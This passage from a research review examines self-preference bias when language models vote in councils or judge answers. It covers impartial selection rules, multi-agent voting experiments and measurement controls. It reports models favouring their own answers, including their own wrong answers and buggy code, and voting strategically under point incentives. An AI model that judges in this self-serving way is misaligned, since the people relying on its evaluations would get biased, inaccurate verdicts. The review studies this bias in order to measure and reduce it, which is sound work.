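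In the panel of five, A qualifies. B also qualifies if ties go to B, because A and B have two votes each without B's own ballot. But a council usually needs one answer. If an outside judge then chooses between the two finalists, the procedure as a whole is no longer impartial, because A could have kept B out of the final by voting for C instead of B.

Other rules of this kind select larger groups, such as the papers for a conference. *Strategyproof Peer Selection using Randomization, Partitioning, and Apportionment* (Aziz, Lev and colleagues, 2019) presents Exact Dollar Partition, which divides agents into clusters. Each agent distributes one point among agents in other clusters. A cluster's share of the points determines how many winners it gets, with a lottery to settle fractions, and its members with the most points win. In the paper's simulations, this rule selected more of the truly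 best agents than earlier impartial rules did.

*PEERNOMINATION* (Mattei, Turrini and Zhydkov, 2020) describes a rule, PeerNomination, that needs no clusters. To select a quarter of the agents, it accepts any agent that at least half of that agent's reviewers place in the top quarter of their lists. The researchers simulated 120 agents with noisy rankings, 1,000 times for each setting. PeerNomination found more of the true top agents than Exact Dollar Partition in most settings, though not when each agent reviewed only five others. When each agent reviewed nine others, it came close to a Borda count, which isn't impartial.

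These results provide little evidence about a council of three or four models. PeerNomination decides on each agent separately, so it can select more or fewer winners than intended. Mattei and colleagues give an example with three agents and one intended winner, in which each agent is ranked first once and is selected with probability 2/3. Exactly one agent wins only 22% of the time, and all three win 30% of the time.

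### Do the assumptions fit language models?

The theory assumes that each voter wants to win and has a disinterested opinion about everyone else. The first assumption may not hold for language models in a council. Margalit and colleagues describe their agents as "prompted evaluators rather than strategic optimizers". An agent that ranks its own answer first may have misjudged the answer rather than voted strategically.

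Under an impartial rule, an agent's ballot can't affect its own chances of winning. If A marks down B's answer, A's chances stay the same whether A did it to win or because it misread the answer. But the rule doesn't correct the ballot, so B may still lose votes it deserved, and a third agent may benefit.

This matters most when agents share a mistake. Suppose A and D both arrive at 12 when the correct answer is 15. Neither can vote for itself, so A votes for D's answer and D votes for A's. An impartial rule allows both votes, even though both support the wrong answer. It also gives agents no reason to judge carefully, since their ballots don't affect their own results.

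The basic theory also doesn't cover favor towards a sibling model, because it assumes that agents who lose don't care who wins. Bloch, Dutta and Dziubiński (2025), in *Peer Selection with Friends and Enemies*, drop this assumption. Their agents most want to win themselves, then want a friend to win, and least want an enemy to win. Every agent knows which agents deserve to win. If the designer knows which agents are neutral towards each other, the designer can count only neutral agents' ballots. This always selects a deserving agent, if there is one, provided that every two agents have a peer who is neutral towards both.

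Suppose models from the same developer are friends and all other pairs are neutral. A council with two models from each of two developers fails the condition, because no member is neutral towards models from both developers. Adding a model from a third developer fixes this. If the designer doesn't know who favors whom, no rule can both remove the incentive to misreport and always select a deserving agent. The assumption that agents know which answers deserve to win is a strong one for language models, whose judgment is in doubt.

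Coordinated misreporting is even harder to prevent. Alon and colleagues showed that a rule that stops groups of agents from gaining by misreporting together can do hardly better than picking a winner at random. This is true even if the rule only has to stop pairs.

A scientific prize needs impartial rules because the best judges are often candidates themselves. With language models, a designer can add as many agents as the budget allows and use them only as judges. The random split is already close to this, because its voters can't win and so don't need to write answers. But extra copies of the same models may share the candidates' mistakes and preferences.

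An impartial rule seems a poor choice for a council of three to five models unless the models downgrade their rivals. It often rejects the answer with the most votes to remove an incentive that the models may not act on. The case for such a rule would be stronger if developers trained models to win these votes. Margalit and colleagues make a similar point about leaderboards based on peer evaluation, and suggest rules that split the agents into groups as a next step if models start to optimize against the leaderboards.

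No one appears to have published a test of an impartial selection rule with language-model agents as of December 2026. The closest work uses peer prediction, which evaluates an agent's report by comparing it with other agents' reports. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (2025) uses peer prediction to reward truthful reports, and *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses it to evaluate and train models. Neither paper tests whether a ballot can affect its author's chances of winning. Fischer and Klimm suggest combining impartial selection with peer prediction, so that agents are rewarded for judging well and can't gain by misreporting.

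Researchers could, with little effort, recount the ballots from an existing council under an impartial rule and compare the winners with a gold label to measure how much accuracy the impartial rule loses. Testing whether models downgrade their rivals would require another experiment, in which the same agent judges the same answers once as a candidate and once as an outsider.

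## Experiments in which agents cast real votes

Few published experiments report how often agents vote for their own answers when the vote decides the group's answer. The most detailed figures come from *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, in which Aaron Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 answer questions as a group. The agents voted with the name of each answer's author hidden in one condition and visible in another.

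### Four models vote on science questions

The agents acted without taking turns, and at each step an agent either submitted a new answer or voted for an existing one and gave a reason. A new answer canceled all earlier votes so everyone could reconsider. Once every agent had submitted an answer and voted, the answer with the most votes won. The agent that wrote it then read all the answers and the reasons for the votes, and wrote the final reply.

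To test the effect of names, the researchers used GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that experts wrote to be hard to answer with a web search. They labeled the answers with "agent1", "agent2" and so on in the hidden condition, and with the models' real names in the other.

| | Names hidden | Names visible |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's self-voting rate | 81.0% | 88.4% |
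| GPT-5's share of wins | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Share of votes that tied | 14.1% | 23.2% |
| Ties with two or more self-voters | 22 | 43 |

When names were visible, self-voting rose for three of the four agents, and Claude and Grok 4 won less often. The paper's text gives exact self-voting rates only for GPT-5, which had the largest increase. Ties rose from 28 questions to 46. Ties with fewer than two self-voters fell from six to three, so the whole increase came from questions where at least two agents voted for themselves.

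GPT-5's own votes probably don't account for all the extra questions it won when names were visible. If it voted once per question, it cast about 15 more votes for itself but won 22 more questions. Other agents may have voted for GPT-5 because of its name. They may also have switched their votes to their own answers, which can help a third agent, as in the earlier plurality example.

Ties may have helped GPT-5 too. The program broke them by the order of the agents in its settings, and the paper doesn't give that order. There were 18 more ties with names visible, so if GPT-5 came early on the list, tie-breaks could explain many of its 22 extra wins. It is also unclear how many of the ties were real deadlocks, because Tian and colleagues count any vote without a majority as a tie. With four voters, this would include a 2–1–1 result, which has a clear leader.

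### Did GPT-5's answers deserve its votes?

There is a simple benchmark for self-voting rates. Suppose authorship has no influence, so that each of $N$ agents votes for answer $j$ with the same probability $p_j$. Agent $j$'s self-voting rate is then $p_j$, and the average rate across the group is

$$\frac{p_1 + \dots + p_N}{N} = \frac{1}{N}.$$

If four agents vote without self-preference, they vote for themselves 25% of the time on average, however much their answers differ in quality. A strong agent often votes for itself, but the weaker agents also vote for it and rarely for themselves.

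GPT-5 voted for its own answer on 81.0% of the questions, but its answer won on only 29.8%. So on at least 51% of the questions (81.0 minus 29.8), it voted for its own answer and a different answer won. The quality of its answers doesn't explain this, because if they had been good enough for any voter to choose them 81% of the time, GPT-5 would have won most of the questions.

This still does not prove self-preference, because the other agents may have been the biased ones and GPT-5 may have been right to vote against them. Tian and colleagues do not report how many self-votes went to correct answers. They also do not make the stricter comparison with another model's wrong answers that *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes for judges.

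Many of the self-votes were probably harmless. GPT-5 answered 84.8% of the questions correctly on its own, so all its self-votes in the hidden condition could have gone to correct answers. Two of the other agents did slightly better alone, so the list often included several answers with the same correct option, in which case the vote only decided whose explanation won.

A model can favor its own answers at a high rate while scoring them harshly. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, a GPT model called Terra ranked its own answer above 93.7% of competitors, yet its scores for its own answers were biased downward by 0.75 points on a scale from 0 to 5, the largest downward bias of any judge. Qwen 3.5 122B inflated its own scores more than all but one of the judges, but ranked its own answer above only 30.2% of competitors because its answers were too weak for the inflation to lift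 them far. Counting first-place votes would make Terra look biased and Qwen look modest. Terra was also among the most self-preferring judges when the researchers compared its rankings with those of the other judges, so the result depends on the measure as well as the model.

### What voting did for accuracy

With names hidden, the group answered 87.4% of the 198 GPQA-Diamond questions correctly, compared with 85.9% for Gemini, the best single model. Tian and colleagues compared the two with McNemar's test, which uses only the questions that one side got right and the other got wrong. The *p*-value was 0.63, so the difference of three questions is consistent with chance.

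The results on two other benchmarks were similar. On IFEval, which tests instruction following, the group scored 88.0% and GPT-5 alone scored 87.4%. On MuSR, which consists of reasoning problems such as murder mysteries, the group scored 68.3%, slightly below Gemini's 69.6%. Neither difference was significant. The group clearly beat Claude, the weakest model on average, on all three benchmarks. Voting was useful here because the user didn't need to know in advance which model would be best.

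At least one agent answered correctly on 189 of the GPQA-Diamond questions (95.5%). The group got 173 right, missing 16 that at least one agent had answered correctly. A perfect vote would have raised accuracy by eight percentage points.

The paper's figures don't show how many of those 16 failures involved self-votes. Two or more agents were correct on five of the questions. On the other 11, only one agent was correct, so its best vote was for its own answer, and a ban on self-votes would have forced it to support a wrong one. The harmful votes on those 11 questions came from the three agents that were wrong, whether they voted for themselves or for each other.

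In one of the paper's examples, the agents had to work out how many of six stars a particular telescope instrument could detect. Claude correctly answered two, noting that the very bright star Canopus would saturate the detector. The other three agents missed this and answered three, and the group selected Gemini's answer. The quoted reason for choosing it was that Gemini had pointed out the saturation, though according to the paper only Claude had done so. A group can therefore lose a correct answer through shared mistakes or careless reading, without any self-preference.

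The researchers don't report accuracy with names visible, so the study doesn't estimate how much accuracy a system gains by hiding names. More ties and more wins for GPT-5 may not have made the group less accurate, since GPT-5's answer and the one it replaced may both have been correct.

### Did hiding the names hide the authors?

Tian and colleagues argue that the hidden condition was effectively anonymous because the agents kept no memory between tasks. Without that memory, an agent can't learn over many questions that "agent2" is GPT-5, but it could still recognize an answer it submitted earlier in the same task.

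The paper's other worked example doesn't show whether Claude could tell its own answer from another agent's. Claude first estimated the distance to a quasar at 6 gigaparsecs. It then noted that "Agent1" had arrived at about 6.1 and another agent at about 8.95, checked the calculation, and changed its answer to the correct value of 8. The researchers describe the 6.1 and 8.95 as other agents' answers, but Agent1's choice was the same as Claude's own.

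If agents knew which answers were their own in both conditions, the comparison measures only the effect of showing names, and the 81.0% in the hidden condition could already include a lot of self-preference. The increase to 88.4% could also come from reputation, since a voter that sees the name "GPT-5" may favor a well-regarded model. Reputation alone is a less natural explanation for the rise in two other agents' self-votes. Experiments that put false names on answers can separate these effects better.

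The results also come from one benchmark and apparently one run per condition. In a rough calculation that treats the two runs as independent, GPT-5's self-votes, its wins and the tie rate each rose by 2.0 to 2.3 standard errors. Chance alone would produce gaps this large about 2% to 4% of the time. The three results are closely related, so they provide less evidence than three separate findings would. Repeating both conditions several times on the same questions would show how much the figures vary between runs.

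In a third condition, names stayed hidden but agents could see the votes cast so far and the reasons for them. The agent that received the first vote won 67.8% of the time, up from 54.1%. A public tally may therefore draw more votes to the first voter's answer if that agent votes for itself. The paper doesn't report how often the first vote was a self-vote.

### Anonymous and public voting among copies of one model

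Kaesberg compared anonymous and public voting in his December 2024 master's thesis, *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*. In the public version, voters saw which agent had proposed each solution, but the votes stayed secret. He tested plurality, ranked and cumulative voting, along with a single judge, on four sets of questions. Anonymous voting did better on some sets and public voting on others, but all the differences were within one standard deviation.

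This doesn't contradict the results for GPT-5, because Kaesberg measured accuracy, not self-votes. Names could have changed who won without changing how often the winner was correct. The test could also have missed a modest effect. In the thesis's main experiments on the same four datasets, the smaller Llama 3 model's accuracy under these voting rules had standard deviations of 0.5 to 4.6 percentage points across three runs.

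The thesis does contain indirect evidence of how often agents vote for themselves. With three agents and one vote each, the group ties and needs another round whenever all three vote for themselves. Under the default anonymous voting, only 5.7% of plurality votes on StrategyQA needed another round with the smaller model, and 0.8% with the larger one. These percentages are upper limits on how often all three agents voted for themselves. If each agent had voted for itself 81% of the time, independently of the others, the group would have tied on at least 53% of questions.

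Kaesberg's agents also tied less often than the 22% expected from three agents voting at random, so they must have converged on the same answer fairly often. This is unsurprising, because the agents shared one base model and so probably had similar tastes and similar biases toward certain positions on the list. Their candidate answers were also often near copies. When a vote is unanimous, exactly one agent in three votes for itself.

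The names in the public version were also less informative than "GPT-5" or "Claude" would be, because they referred to expert roles that the same model had invented and then played. Voters couldn't use them to tell which answer came from a stronger model, which may explain why revealing them made no clear difference to accuracy.

### When winning earns points

However, sharing a base model doesn't always keep self-voting low. In *NomicLaw*, Hota and Jokinen (2025) had agents propose laws for dilemmas about AI, such as a collision involving a self-driving car. In each of five rounds, every agent proposed a rule, argued for it and voted for one proposal, which could be its own. The agents could see all earlier proposals, votes and scores.

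The researchers tested groups of five copies of one model and mixed groups of ten different models. In the five-copy groups, Llama 2 agents voted for their own answers 87% of the time, Qwen 3 agents 74% and Gemma 2 agents 55%. If authorship had no influence, the rate would be 20%. Answer quality is unlikely to explain the excess, because no copy is systematically better than the others.

The scoring system gives a simpler explanation. An agent earned 10 points if its proposal won and 5 points if the vote was tied or undecided. If all five agents vote for themselves, each gets 5 points. If one votes for a rival, that rival wins with two votes and gets 10 points, while the agent that switched gets nothing. An agent trying to maximize its score should therefore vote for itself whenever it expects the others to vote for themselves. These self-votes may reflect an incentive to win or to deadlock,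 and are weak evidence of which proposal the agent considered best.

Self-voting rates in the mixed groups ranged from 3% for Gemma 3 to 44% for Llama 3, with most models between 15% and 33%. Hota and Jokinen conclude that diversity among models suppresses self-support. That may be true, but the mixed groups were also twice as large as the five-copy groups, which halves the benchmark from 20% to 10%. Most of the mixed-group rates were still above 10%. The five-copy results come from only one run per scenario and 100 votes per model, and the researchers rightly treat them as descriptive. Gemma 2's standard deviation of 46 percentage points suggests that some of its agents voted for themselves almost every time and others almost never.

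Voting for oneself didn't lead to many wins in a group of ten agents. Llama 3 had the highest self-voting rate and Gemma 3 the lowest, but each won only one of the 120 rounds. DeepSeek-R1 won 21, and 30 rounds ended without a winner. One self-vote is only a tenth of the total, so an agent needs votes from others to win unless the remaining votes are widely scattered. The proposals had no gold label, so neither the self-votes nor the wins can be checked against the proposals' quality.

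### Blind votes among AI tutors

In *Voting Protocols as Coordination Mechanisms for Role-Constrained Multi-Agent Tutoring Systems*, Qiu and Gill (2026) tested four agents that tutored a simulated student. Their different roles gave them a good reason to prefer different answers. One broke problems into steps, one corrected misconceptions, one offered encouragement, and one prompted the student to reflect. All four ran on Claude Sonnet 4.5.

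Each agent proposed a response, criticized the full set of anonymous proposals, revised its own and voted. The program hid who wrote each proposal and gave each voter a newly shuffled list labeled A to D. The shuffling makes label order a less likely source of false self-preference than in LLM Council, where each model kept the same letter. The voting prompt described the voter as an impartial educational assessor and told it not to guess who had written what. But a proposal's content can still give away its author's role. For example, a proposal full of encouragement is easy to attribute.

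Qiu and Gill don't report how often agents voted for their own proposals, but their figures set some limits. If all four agents vote for themselves on a plurality ballot, the vote ties, and the program runs another round of criticism and voting. If that also ties, a fixed order of roles determines the winner. This tiebreak was needed in only 10% of plurality votes, so all four agents voted for themselves in both rounds at most that often.

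One printed example with cumulative voting allows a more direct inference. Each of the four agents had 25 points to distribute. Before the revisions, the encouraging proposal received 7 points in total, so its author must have given at least 18 of its own points to rival proposals. After the revisions, the proposal received 16 points, so its author still gave at least 9 points to rivals. This is a single example, which the researchers chose to illustrate a change of winner, but it shows that an agent can give most of its points to proposals from other roles.

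The leading proposal before revision lost the final vote in 56% to 70% of cases, depending on the voting rule. The 56% was under cumulative voting, where the distribution of points shifted by only 8% on average. The contests must often have been close, so a few points of self-preference could have changed the winner. Some of the changes may also have been random, which the study didn't test by having agents vote twice on unchanged proposals. Its results for student learning don't show whether self-support changed the outcomes, because they compare voting rules, not votes with and without self-support.

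### Leaving the proposer out

Some systems don't let agents vote on their own proposals. In the negotiation experiments of *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough* (2026), one agent proposes a deal and all the others vote to accept or reject it. The voters see who proposed the deal, the public reasons for it and the history of earlier rounds, but not the votes already cast in the current round.

Excluding the proposer from the vote has fewer drawbacks here than in a vote among several answers. The proposer would presumably accept its own deal, so its vote would add little information. Exclusion also doesn't force it to support a rival's proposal, because only one proposal is up for a vote. The remaining votes are still not neutral judgments of quality, because each agent is instructed to consider how much it would gain from the deal and whether it could get a better one in a later round.

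## Experiments that separate self-preference from merit

Live votes rarely come with a record of which answer was best, so most evidence on self-preference comes from a simpler test in which a model picks the better of two answers, one of them its own.

Suppose a judge chooses between answers that include its own on 100 questions and picks its own 80 times. As with self-votes, the count alone doesn't show how much of this is bias and how much is merit. The problem is worst for strong models, which write better answers and also judge more accurately, according to *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation* (2025). Researchers have tried several ways to control for answer quality, and the amount of bias they find depends heavily on the method.

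### Comparison with gold judgments

One method uses other models to estimate how often the judge's answer deserved to win. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) subtract that figure from how often the judge picks its own answer. They call the result the DBG score, after the difference between the biased judge and the gold judge.

Let $\delta$ be the amount by which the judge's answer is better than its rival's, and $b$ the judge's bias toward its own answer. The judge picks its own answer with probability $\sigma(\delta + b)$, where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge would pick it with probability $\sigma(\delta)$. The DBG score is the average difference over all questions:

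$$\text{DBG} = \mathbb{E}[\sigma(\delta + b) - \sigma(\delta)].$$

If $b$ is zero, the score is zero no matter how good the judge's answers are. If the gold judges preferred the judge's answer on 70 of the 100 questions above, the judge's score would be 10 percentage points.

The gold judgments combined the verdicts of GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. The main test used 500 user requests from the AlpacaEval collection, and each judge under test received every pair of answers in both orders.

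In one pairing, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct picked its own answer over that of Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct 52.3% of the time, while Llama picked Qwen's answer 50.0% of the time. The gold judges picked Qwen's answer 54.5% of the time, so Qwen slightly underrated its own answers and Llama overrated its own by 4.5 points. Without the gold judges' choices, one might wrongly conclude that Qwen favors itself.

Small models seemed far more biased than large ones. Against the same Llama model, the Qwen2.5 version with 0.5 billion parameters had a DBG score of 41.7 points, and the version with 14 billion had 2.1. However, random error can produce this pattern without any bias. Suppose a judge gets a share $e$ of its verdicts wrong, whoever wrote the answers, and its own answer is better on a share $a$ of the questions. It then picks its own answer at a rate of

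$$a(1 - e) + (1 - a)e = a + e(1 - 2a),$$

so its DBG score is $e(1 - 2a)$. This is positive if the judge usually writes the worse answer and negative if it usually writes the better one. A judge that flips a coin and deserves to win 8% of the time would score 42 points.

The researchers also tested whether models trained to reason at length are fairer judges. They compared three models built on Qwen2.5-32B. The ordinary version overrated itself by 2.6 points, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B by 4.8, and QwQ-32B by 0.6. The researchers conclude that reasoning models are not necessarily less biased. This is fair, but the gap between 2.6 and 4.8 points is only 11 verdicts out of 500. QwQ also had little room to overrate itself, because the gold judges preferred its answers 92.4% of the time.

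Gold judgments from models also contain errors. They agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 pairs of answers. Most of the disagreements canceled out, so the overall win rates differed by only three points (66% and 63%), but that difference is as large as many of the DBG scores for big models.

In a further test, DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both answers in the same style. This cut Llama-3.1-8B's score from 18.7 to 7.2 points and Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct's from 2.0 to 1.2. Part of the preference seems to depend on style, which anonymization alone does not remove.

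### Questions with checkable answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used tasks that a program can check, so they didn't need gold judges. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* covers three kinds of task: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions (MMLU) and programming exercises (MBPP+). Each of eleven open-weight judges compared its own answers with those of the same seven rival models. The judges saw each pair in both orders and could declare a tie.

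To separate legitimate from harmful self-preference, the researchers kept only questions on which exactly one of the two answers was correct. They then calculated two figures for each judge and rival, and averaged them over the rivals:

$$\text{legitimate share} = \frac{\text{picks of its own correct answer}}{\text{all picks of its own answer}}$$

$$\text{harmful rate} = \frac{\text{picks of its own wrong answer}}{\text{questions on which its own answer is wrong}}$$

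Suppose the judge in the opening example is correct on 70 questions and its rival on the other 30. The judge picks its own answer on 65 of the 70 and on 15 of the 30. Its legitimate share is 65 out of 80, or 81%, and its harmful rate is 15 out of 30, or 50%. Comparing its win rate with the gold label shows an excess of only 10 points, because the 5 deserved wins it missed offset 5 of the 15 wins it didn't deserve.

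On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B had a legitimate share of 97.3% and a harmful rate of 86.2%. Both figures can be high because the model was seldom wrong on a problem that its rival solved. Stronger models generally had higher legitimate shares and higher harmful rates, though the latter pattern was weaker on the programming exercises.

Neither figure measures bias by itself. A judge that votes at random would have a legitimate share of 97% if it answered 97% of the questions correctly. A high harmful rate may mean only that the judge repeats its own mistake.

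The 86.2% average is also less reliable because it weights every rival equally. The rate was 100% against the five weakest rivals, but 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50.0% against Mistral Small. Weak models rarely solve problems that Qwen2.5-72B gets wrong, so each 100% figure probably comes from only a few questions.

Voting groups often consist of models of similar strength, so the results against strong rivals are more relevant to them. In these results, a judge can have a low harmful rate and still be wrong in most of its votes for itself. On MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B picked its own wrong answer over a correct one from GPT-4o only 20.7% of the time. But it seldom preferred its own answer at all, and when it did and only one of the two answers was correct, its own was the correct one just 45.0% of the time.

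Rates of harmful self-preference fell when judges wrote out their reasoning before the verdict. The rate for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 dropped from 56.9% to 19.3%, but the rate for Llama-3.3-70B on MMLU fell only from 73.4% to 68.5%.

### A control for ordinary judging errors

A judge that can't solve a problem may fail to recognize the correct solution no matter who wrote the alternative. In *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, Dani Roytburg and colleagues control for this. For each question where the judge's answer is worse than its rival's, they find another model whose answer is also worse than the rival's. The judge then compares that model's answer, instead of its own, with the rival's.

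Let $s(\text{own})$ be the probability that the judge picks its own inferior answer over the rival's, and $s(\text{other})$ the probability that it picks the stand-in's. The excess on each question is

$$\Delta = s(\text{own}) - s(\text{other}).$$

If the average excess is zero, the judge makes the same mistakes whether or not its own answer is involved.

Two hypothetical judges, X and Y, show what the control adds. Both have the record from the opening example.

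| | Judge X | Judge Y |
|---|---|---|
| Picks its own answer | 80 of 100 | 80 of 100 |
| Picks its own wrong answer | 15 of 30 | 15 of 30 |
| Picks another model's wrong answer to the same questions | 15 of 30 | 9 of 30 |
| Excess for its own answer | 0 points | 20 points |

Models X and Y have the same raw preference, the same 10-point excess over the gold label and the same harmful rate. But X picks other models' wrong answers as often as its own, so its apparent self-preference disappears when those two rates are compared. Y picks its own wrong answers more often than other models', so its self-preference remains.

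Roytburg and colleagues applied the control to 37,448 evaluation pairs from four earlier experiments, including those of Chen, Wei and colleagues and *Beyond the Surface*. On average, ordinary judging errors accounted for 89.6% of the preference for inferior answers, leaving 10.4%. About half of the individual results were no longer statistically significant.

Judges varied widely, and in the average, those that favored other models offset those that favored themselves. On MATH500, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own inferior answers an average probability of 54.1%, and 20.0 points of this remained after the control. On the same problems, Llama-3.1-70B gave its own inferior answers an average of 28.3%, which fell to −2.1 points after the control, so it slightly preferred the stand-ins' answers.

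The control also reverses the finding that small models are the most biased. The table combines the two studies' results for Qwen2.5 judges of different sizes, all compared with Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct on AlpacaEval.

| Judge | Excess over gold judgments, all requests | Excess over a stand-in, requests the judge lost |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 41.7 points | −0.2 points |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.1 points | 9.2 points |
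| Qwen2.5-32B | 2.6 points | 11.9 points |

The smallest model gave a probability of 49.8% to its own inferior answers and 50.0% to the stand-ins'. It was choosing almost at random, which explains its high DBG score. The larger models made fewer mistakes, but their mistakes favored their own answers.

The main weakness of the control is that two answers can both lose to a rival without being equally bad. When GPT-4 judged news summaries, its excess was −17.8 points on one dataset and −22.8 on the other. GPT-4 may be biased against its own summaries, or the losing summaries from its stand-ins, which included Llama-3.1-405B and DeepSeek-V3, may have been better than its own.

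A stricter version used only stand-ins with the same wrong final answer as the judge. A judge that repeats its own miscalculation should then rate both answers equally, so the miscalculation should not make it favor its own. Averaged over the three checkable datasets, the excess was 7.9 points for Qwen2.5-72B and 13.5 for Llama-3.3-70B, but close to zero or negative for most of the other judges. The remaining preference must come from how the answers are written or reasoned, possibly because a model is familiar with its own phrasing.

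### Checklist scoring

In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) studied judges that assess one answer at a time instead of comparing two. The judge reads the answer and one criterion, such as a ban on commas, and decides whether the answer meets the criterion.

Let $O(J, G)$ be the overestimation rate of judge $J$ for model $G$. Of all the criteria that $G$'s answers fail, this is the share that $J$ wrongly marks as met. The measure of self-preference is the ratio

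$$\frac{O(J, J)}{\text{average of } O(J, G) \text{ over models } G \text{ from other families}}.$$

The ratio divides the rate at which a judge overlooks its own failures by the rate at which it overlooks other models' failures. This corrects for general leniency, much as the stand-ins do in the pairwise test. A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge is twice as likely to overlook its own failures as those of other models.

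The researchers tested twelve judges on three benchmarks. They also asked the nine open-weight judges whether they had written each answer, then calculated separate ratios for answers the judges recognized as their own and answers they didn't.

| Benchmark | Criteria | Range over twelve judges | Recognized as own | Not recognized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Checkable instructions | 0.98–1.47 | 1.16 | 1.09 |
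| LiveCodeBench | Tests that code must pass | 0.83–20.15 | 1.88 | 0.72 |
| HealthBench | Human-written criteria for medical chats | 0.71–1.54 | 1.01 | 0.78 |

On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. The difference between recognized and unrecognized answers was also small enough to be due to chance. On LiveCodeBench the difference was large, and judges were lenient toward their own code when they recognized it and harsh when they didn't. Recognition may not cause the leniency, since a judge may be more inclined to claim code that looks correct to it.

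The ratio of 20.15 is for GPT-5, which wrongly passed 38.0% of the tests that its own code failed, compared with 1.9% for code from unrelated models. Since GPT-5 was the best programmer in the group, its bugs may have been harder to spot. Pombal and colleagues therefore compared it with one similarly capable model at a time, using only tests that both models' code failed. The ratio fell to 5.5 against Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 12.3 against Qwen3-235B, which is still a large effect. But two programs can fail the same test because of different bugs, and GPT-5 may miss its own bugs because it repeats the reasoning errors that caused them.

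Measuring self-preference as a ratio also makes accurate judges look worse. On LiveCodeBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 overlooked 29.7% of its own failures and 16.6% of other models', a ratio of 1.78 and a gap of 13 percentage points. Llama 4 Maverick overlooked 77.8% and 57.9%, so its ratio was lower, at 1.34, but its gap was larger, at 20 points.

HealthBench has no objective answer key, so the researchers used a majority vote of five judges as the gold label. GPT-5 scored itself 4.6 points too high on a 100-point scale, relative to its general severity. Some of the tested judges were also among the five voters, which makes them look less biased than they are. Leaving out each judge's own vote raised the ratio for GPT-oss-120B from 1.00 to 1.30.

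### Why the results differ

Some of the disagreement comes from using different measures. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that reasoning before the verdict reduces harmful self-preference, while Pombal and colleagues found that more reasoning effort doesn't reduce it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more accurate on IFEval when it reasoned at high effort, but its ratio rose from 0.98 to 1.63. These findings are compatible because a judge's harmful rate falls when it makes fewer mistakes about its own answers, but its ratio still rises if its mistakes about other models' answers decline faster.

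Roytburg and colleagues also used their control to retest the effect of reasoning and considered the results inconsistent. In their tables, the excess fell in 11 of 15 combinations of judge and dataset, but it rose from 9.4 to 18.9 points for Qwen2.5-7B on MATH500 and from −2.8 to 18.4 for Qwen2.5-14B. Reasoning probably makes judges more accurate in most cases, but it does not reliably reduce favoritism.

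Self-preference varies by task, even with the same judge and measure. After the control, Llama-3.3-70B's excess self-preference was 23.3 points on MMLU, 9.0 on programming exercises and −3.8 on mathematics. MMLU questions have a single correct option, so these results don't fit the rule that objective tasks are free of self-preference.

The excess also varies by judge. On MMLU, it was 19.3 points for Qwen2.5-72B, 0.9 for Gemma-2-27B and −12.6 for Llama-3.2-3B. The best models do not always favor themselves most. In the medical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, the two GPT judges had the largest self-preference, although their answers placed second and fourth. After a correction based on other judges' scores, *K-Bench* (2026) found a clear excess for the newer GPT-5.6 Sol in scores of scientific work.

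These differences explain how one study can attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to ordinary errors while another reports a twentyfold effect. The 90% is an average over mostly older and smaller judges, and the twentyfold figure is a ratio for one very accurate judge on one task. *PRIMEAPE* (2026) combines two of the controls by measuring how much more a judge favors a related model than human labels do, then subtracting the same excess for six unrelated judges. The difference was still positive for most pairs of judge and related model, so judging errors seem unlikely to explain all of the preference.

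### From a judge to a voter

Unlike a voter in a council, a judge in a pairwise test sees only two answers and hasn't discussed them with the models that wrote them. Researchers also average the judge's verdicts over both orders, while a council voter usually sees the list only once. The order of the answers can matter more than which model wrote them. In *Beyond the Surface*, three commercial models changed more than 45% of their verdicts when the answers swapped places.

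The judging format may also change the size of the bias. On IFEval, Pombal and colleagues found much more self-preference in pairwise comparisons than in checklist scoring. A plurality or ranked ballot is closer to a pairwise comparison, since the agent weighs its own answer against the others. But these results don't directly give a self-voting rate for a group of four.

A rough calculation can still show how much this might matter. In the vote on 198 science questions described earlier, GPT-5 alone was wrong on about 30, and all four agents were wrong on nine. If GPT-5 was equally accurate in the group, there were about 21 questions on which it was wrong and another agent was right. A 20-point excess, as large as that of Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500, would add about four harmful self-votes, which could decide a few close contests.

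GPT-5 voted for its own answer over the winning one about 100 times, and most of these votes were probably harmless because both answers were correct. The studies with checkable answers provide little evidence about such cases, because their measures of harmful self-preference exclude questions on which both answers are correct. Self-preference could therefore be common in a vote yet reduce accuracy only slightly. It would matter more for essays or advice, where two acceptable answers can differ in quality.

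The stand-in results also suggest a limit to self-vote exclusion. On the MATH500 problems that Qwen2.5-72B got wrong, it gave its own answer an average probability of 54.1% and other models' inferior answers 34.1%. If the program barred self-votes and another wrong answer was on the list, the agent might often vote for that instead. Exclusion would remove the 20-point advantage the agent gives its own answer, but not the errors that lead it to give other models' inferior answers 34.1%.

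## Whether models recognize their own unsigned text

Anonymization removes names but leaves the text unchanged. In the clinical rankings by Ansari and colleagues, all eight judges favored their own unsigned answers despite instructions not to infer which model wrote each one. They may have recognized their own style, or they may have preferred it without identifying it as their own. Disguising the author should remove the bias if recognition causes it. Otherwise, a disguise helps only if it also changes the features the judge prefers.

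### The case for recognition

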